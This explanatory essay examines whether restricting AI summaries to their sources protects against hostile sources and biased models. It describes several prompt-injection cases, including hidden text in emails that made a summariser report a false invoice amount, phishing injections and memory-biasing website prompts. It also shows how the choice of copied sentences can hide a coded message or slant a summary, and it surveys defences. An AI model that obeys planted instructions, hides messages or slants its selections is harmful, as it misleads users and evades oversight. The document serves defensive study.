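Automatic deletion would work badly here because it would remove 98 sound sentences along with the 16 additions and leave four additions in place. It would probably remove paraphrases and deductions most often, since GauntletScore's errors on one set of Wikipedia claims came mostly from rejecting fair paraphrases or objecting to trivial missing details. Replacing each flagged sentence with the matching source passage would preserve more of the content, but the text would read less smoothly.

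The same checker is more useful when a person reviews the sentences it flags. The reviewer examines 114 sentences instead of 1,000 and can still find 16 of the 20 additions. But six out of seven alarms are false, and Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms.

A second checker could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 real alarms and 10 of the 98 false ones. More than half of the remaining alarms would be real, but the system would miss seven additions instead of four. Real checkers tend to share some mistakes, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

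Another option is to approve only the clearest cases automatically. When GauntletScore's two fast models both rated a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time, but only a fifth of the claims met that condition. People would have to review the rest or leave them to a less reliable check.

The four missed additions in the example are spread among 886 approved sentences, so spot checks are unlikely to find them. A random sample of 100 approved sentences would contain 0.45 additions on average. If a single addition could do serious harm, as in a leaflet about medicine doses, someone still has to compare every sentence with the source.

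## What the restriction does against hostile sources and biased models

The restriction ties an output to its source, so it gives little protection when someone has written the source to mislead. It also lets the model select which parts of the source to include, so a biased model can slant a summary without adding anything.

### When the source is false

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain reports that he spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that called him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and described a championship he had invented. He says ChatGPT and Google then repeated the claim. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated it within a day, while Claude did not.

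If Germain's article were the source, an assistant under the restriction would have to repeat his claim without a warning, just as it would have to repeat a wrong dose in a medicine leaflet. It could still attribute the claim, as in "According to Germain's website, he is the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists." That sentence is true even though the championship never took place, and the reader learns that the only evidence is Germain's own word. To attribute a claim, the assistant needs to know where the text came from, so the source should include its author and address.

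### Instructions planted in a document

A language model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of text, and it may follow an instruction in the document as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, measured its effect on summaries in August 2026. Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, prepared two emails about an invoice that looked almost identical on screen. One of them also contained text that the recipient couldn't see, with a false amount, a false date and an instruction to the summariser. Claude Haiku 4.5 summarised each email ten times:

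| Content of the summary | Ordinary email | Email with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| False invoice amount | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name from the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Deadline from the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one, and there was no sign in any summary that the email contained conflicting information. But Gibney tested only one message and one model, in a system without any of the recommended safeguards. He also used a setting that removes nearly all randomness from the model's output, so ten successes are only slightly stronger evidence than one. The experiment can't show how often such an attack would work against a commercial product.

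Whether these summaries broke the restriction depends on what counts as the source. The false amount was in the full text the model received but not in the visible text, so a checker given the full text would find support for it, while one given only the visible text should reject it as an addition. Gibney recommends passing the summariser only what the recipient can see, which removes the planted text before the model reads it.

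This precaution doesn't help if the false text is visible. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Gibney's team changed a summary by forging content in an email thread, without using hidden text or anything worded as a command. A summary of a forged thread, like a summary of Germain's article, can be faithful to its source and still mislead the reader.

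Attackers already use planted instructions. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants. After a researcher demonstrated a similar weakness in Gmail's summaries, Google updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). These filters make attacks harder but can't be guaranteed to stop them all.

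### Limiting actions and limiting content

Other defences assume that some planted instructions will get through, and limit the damage they can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle.

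One defense is for the assistant to fix its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a step to this plan, but it can change the email's text.

Another of the six comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, and uses two models with ordinary software between them. To summarise an email, the system takes three steps:

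1. The privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, requests the latest email. The software fetches it and stores it under the label A.
2. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads A and summarises it. The software stores the summary under the label B.
3. The privileged model instructs the software to show B to the user.

An instruction in the email can't make the system delete or forward anything, because the model that can act receives only the labels. But the user still reads the quarantined model's output, including any false invoice amount. Willison warns that this text could also persuade the user to do something harmful.

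Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, also limit content. Their quarantined model may pass on only numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a fixed list. In their shopping assistant, it reduces each product review to two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs, so a review of any length can pass at most log₂ 121 ≈ 6.9 bits to the model that does the buying, and none of the pairs is an instruction.

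The assistant then takes the median of the scores, which limits the effect of any single review. If seven reviews score a product 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6, the median is 4. Adding one dishonest 10 leaves it at 4, but adding seven would raise it to 8.

The success rate of planted instructions fell to zero in Jacob and colleagues' tests. They left attacks that rely on false information out of scope, and their design would pass on a false invoice amount because it lets numbers through.

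The restriction on additions could catch that amount, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions. A faithful summary of a confidential report is still a leak if the assistant emails it to a stranger. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. Even if the summary was flawless, the change to the assistant's memory could bias its later answers.

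The following table compares three limits, assuming that each works as intended:

| Threat | The model that reads the text can't act | It may pass on only numbers and fixed choices | The output must follow from the visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to forward private emails | stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| Hidden text that urges the reader to follow a link | not stopped | stopped | stopped |
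| Hidden false amount | not stopped | not stopped | stopped |
| Visible false amount | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped |

### The choice that copying leaves

Extraction guarantees that passages are quoted exactly, but not that the right ones are selected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by showing only highlighted passages from the official leaflet. A manipulative prompt can't make it show any other text, but could make it leave out the passage on who shouldn't take the medicine.

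A model's own bias can affect the selection in the same way. Suppose a model must summarise a 20-sentence report by copying five of its sentences. The number of possible selections is

20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504,

so the choice can carry up to log₂ 15,504 ≈ 13.9 bits. If the model also chooses the order, each selection has 5! = 120 arrangements. That makes 1,860,480 possible outputs, and the maximum rises to about 20.8 bits.

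The information in the choice of sentences comes from the model, because the source is the same whichever sentences the model picks. Two people could agree on a code in which each pair of letters corresponds to a different selection of sentences from the report. There are only 26 × 26 = 676 pairs, so one person could send the other any two letters by choosing which sentences to quote. Every sentence would be verbatim, but the report would not contain the message. If the order could vary too, there would be enough outputs for any four letters (26⁴ = 456,976).

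A slant uses the same freedom. Suppose that ten of the report's sentences favour a new ferry terminal and ten oppose it:

| Favourable sentences among the five | Possible selections | Share of all selections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 252 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 13.5% |
| 2 | 5,400 | 34.8% |
| 3 | 5,400 | 34.8% |
| 4 | 2,100 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 252 | 1.6% |

A biased model could choose five favourable sentences every time, and every summary would pass a check for additions. Training a model against such a checker would therefore not discourage this bias. Free rewriting gives a biased model even more room to slant the text, as the opinion shifts in edited social media posts showed.

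One lopsided summary is weak evidence of a slant, since a random selection would contain four or five favourable sentences about 15% of the time. The probability that summaries of ten similar reports would all come out that way by chance is 0.15¹⁰, or less than one in 100 million. An auditor therefore needs many summaries to detect a slant, while most users see only one summary of each document.

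### Evidence of slanted selection

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, looked for slants in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 wrote the summaries. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared this with the 1,242 original speeches. They treated content missing from the summary as omission and content the speech didn't support as misrepresentation.

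The Claude models' summaries covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mainly because of omissions rather than false statements about the other parties. Speaking order also affected coverage. The Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 was the least affected.

The models wrote these summaries in their own words, so the study doesn't test copying directly, but a model that copies also has to select whom to include. The comparison between parties controlled for speaking order but not for the length or style of the speeches, which may explain part of the difference.

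The direction of the slant varies between studies. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. Centrist views made up only 4% to 22% of the summaries, while right-leaning content made up 38% to 66% for most models. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models tended towards centrist framing. These results may be compatible, because a summary that mixes left-wing and right-wing points could seem centrist overall while containing few centrist views.

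Human writers also select and emphasise, but perhaps less strongly than models do. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that news summaries from 27 models often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, than human-written ones.

### Remedies for slanted selection

A user can reduce the model's choice by setting a rule in advance. Suppose the 20-sentence report has five paragraphs of four sentences each. If the model must copy one sentence from each paragraph and keep them in order, it has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible outputs, or 10 bits of choice instead of 20.8. If it must copy the first sentence of each paragraph, it has no choice. Ordinary software can enforce both rules, whereas a request for "the most important sentences" leaves the decision to the model.

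Cunningham and colleagues' results also favour fixed procedures over general requests. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on the speaking-order bias. The bias shrank when the models first summarised every speech under the same headings, such as the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and then combined the results by heading. The difference between parties remained, perhaps because the models still selected what to keep from each speech. In Phi-4's summaries, this difference became measurable only with the new procedure, because the model had previously left out so many speakers.

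A fixed rule is easy to exploit. An author who knows that an assistant copies the first sentence of every paragraph can put the most misleading claims there. Such a rule makes sense when the user trusts the source's author more than the model.

Comparing summaries from several models can reveal what one of them left out. If three models each have a 30% chance of omitting an important sentence, and the omissions are independent, all three will omit it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the models share a bias, all three could omit it as much as 30% of the time. *When Bigger Isn't Better* found too little centrist content in the summaries from every model family it tested, so agreement between models is weak evidence of balance. A random selection of sentences is a useful extra comparison because it favours no side, although it will often miss the main points.

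Easy access to the full source helps against both slanted selection and planted text. When a summary consists of copied sentences, software can highlight them in the original document, so the reader sees their context and what the model left out. If the software also shows hidden text that the model received, a planted passage like the one in Gibney's test becomes obvious.

Few readers follow links, as the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study showed, so the original should be open beside the summary from the start. Even then, highlighting draws attention to the sentences the model chose. To judge whether the selection is fair, a reader has to read some of the sentences the model left out.
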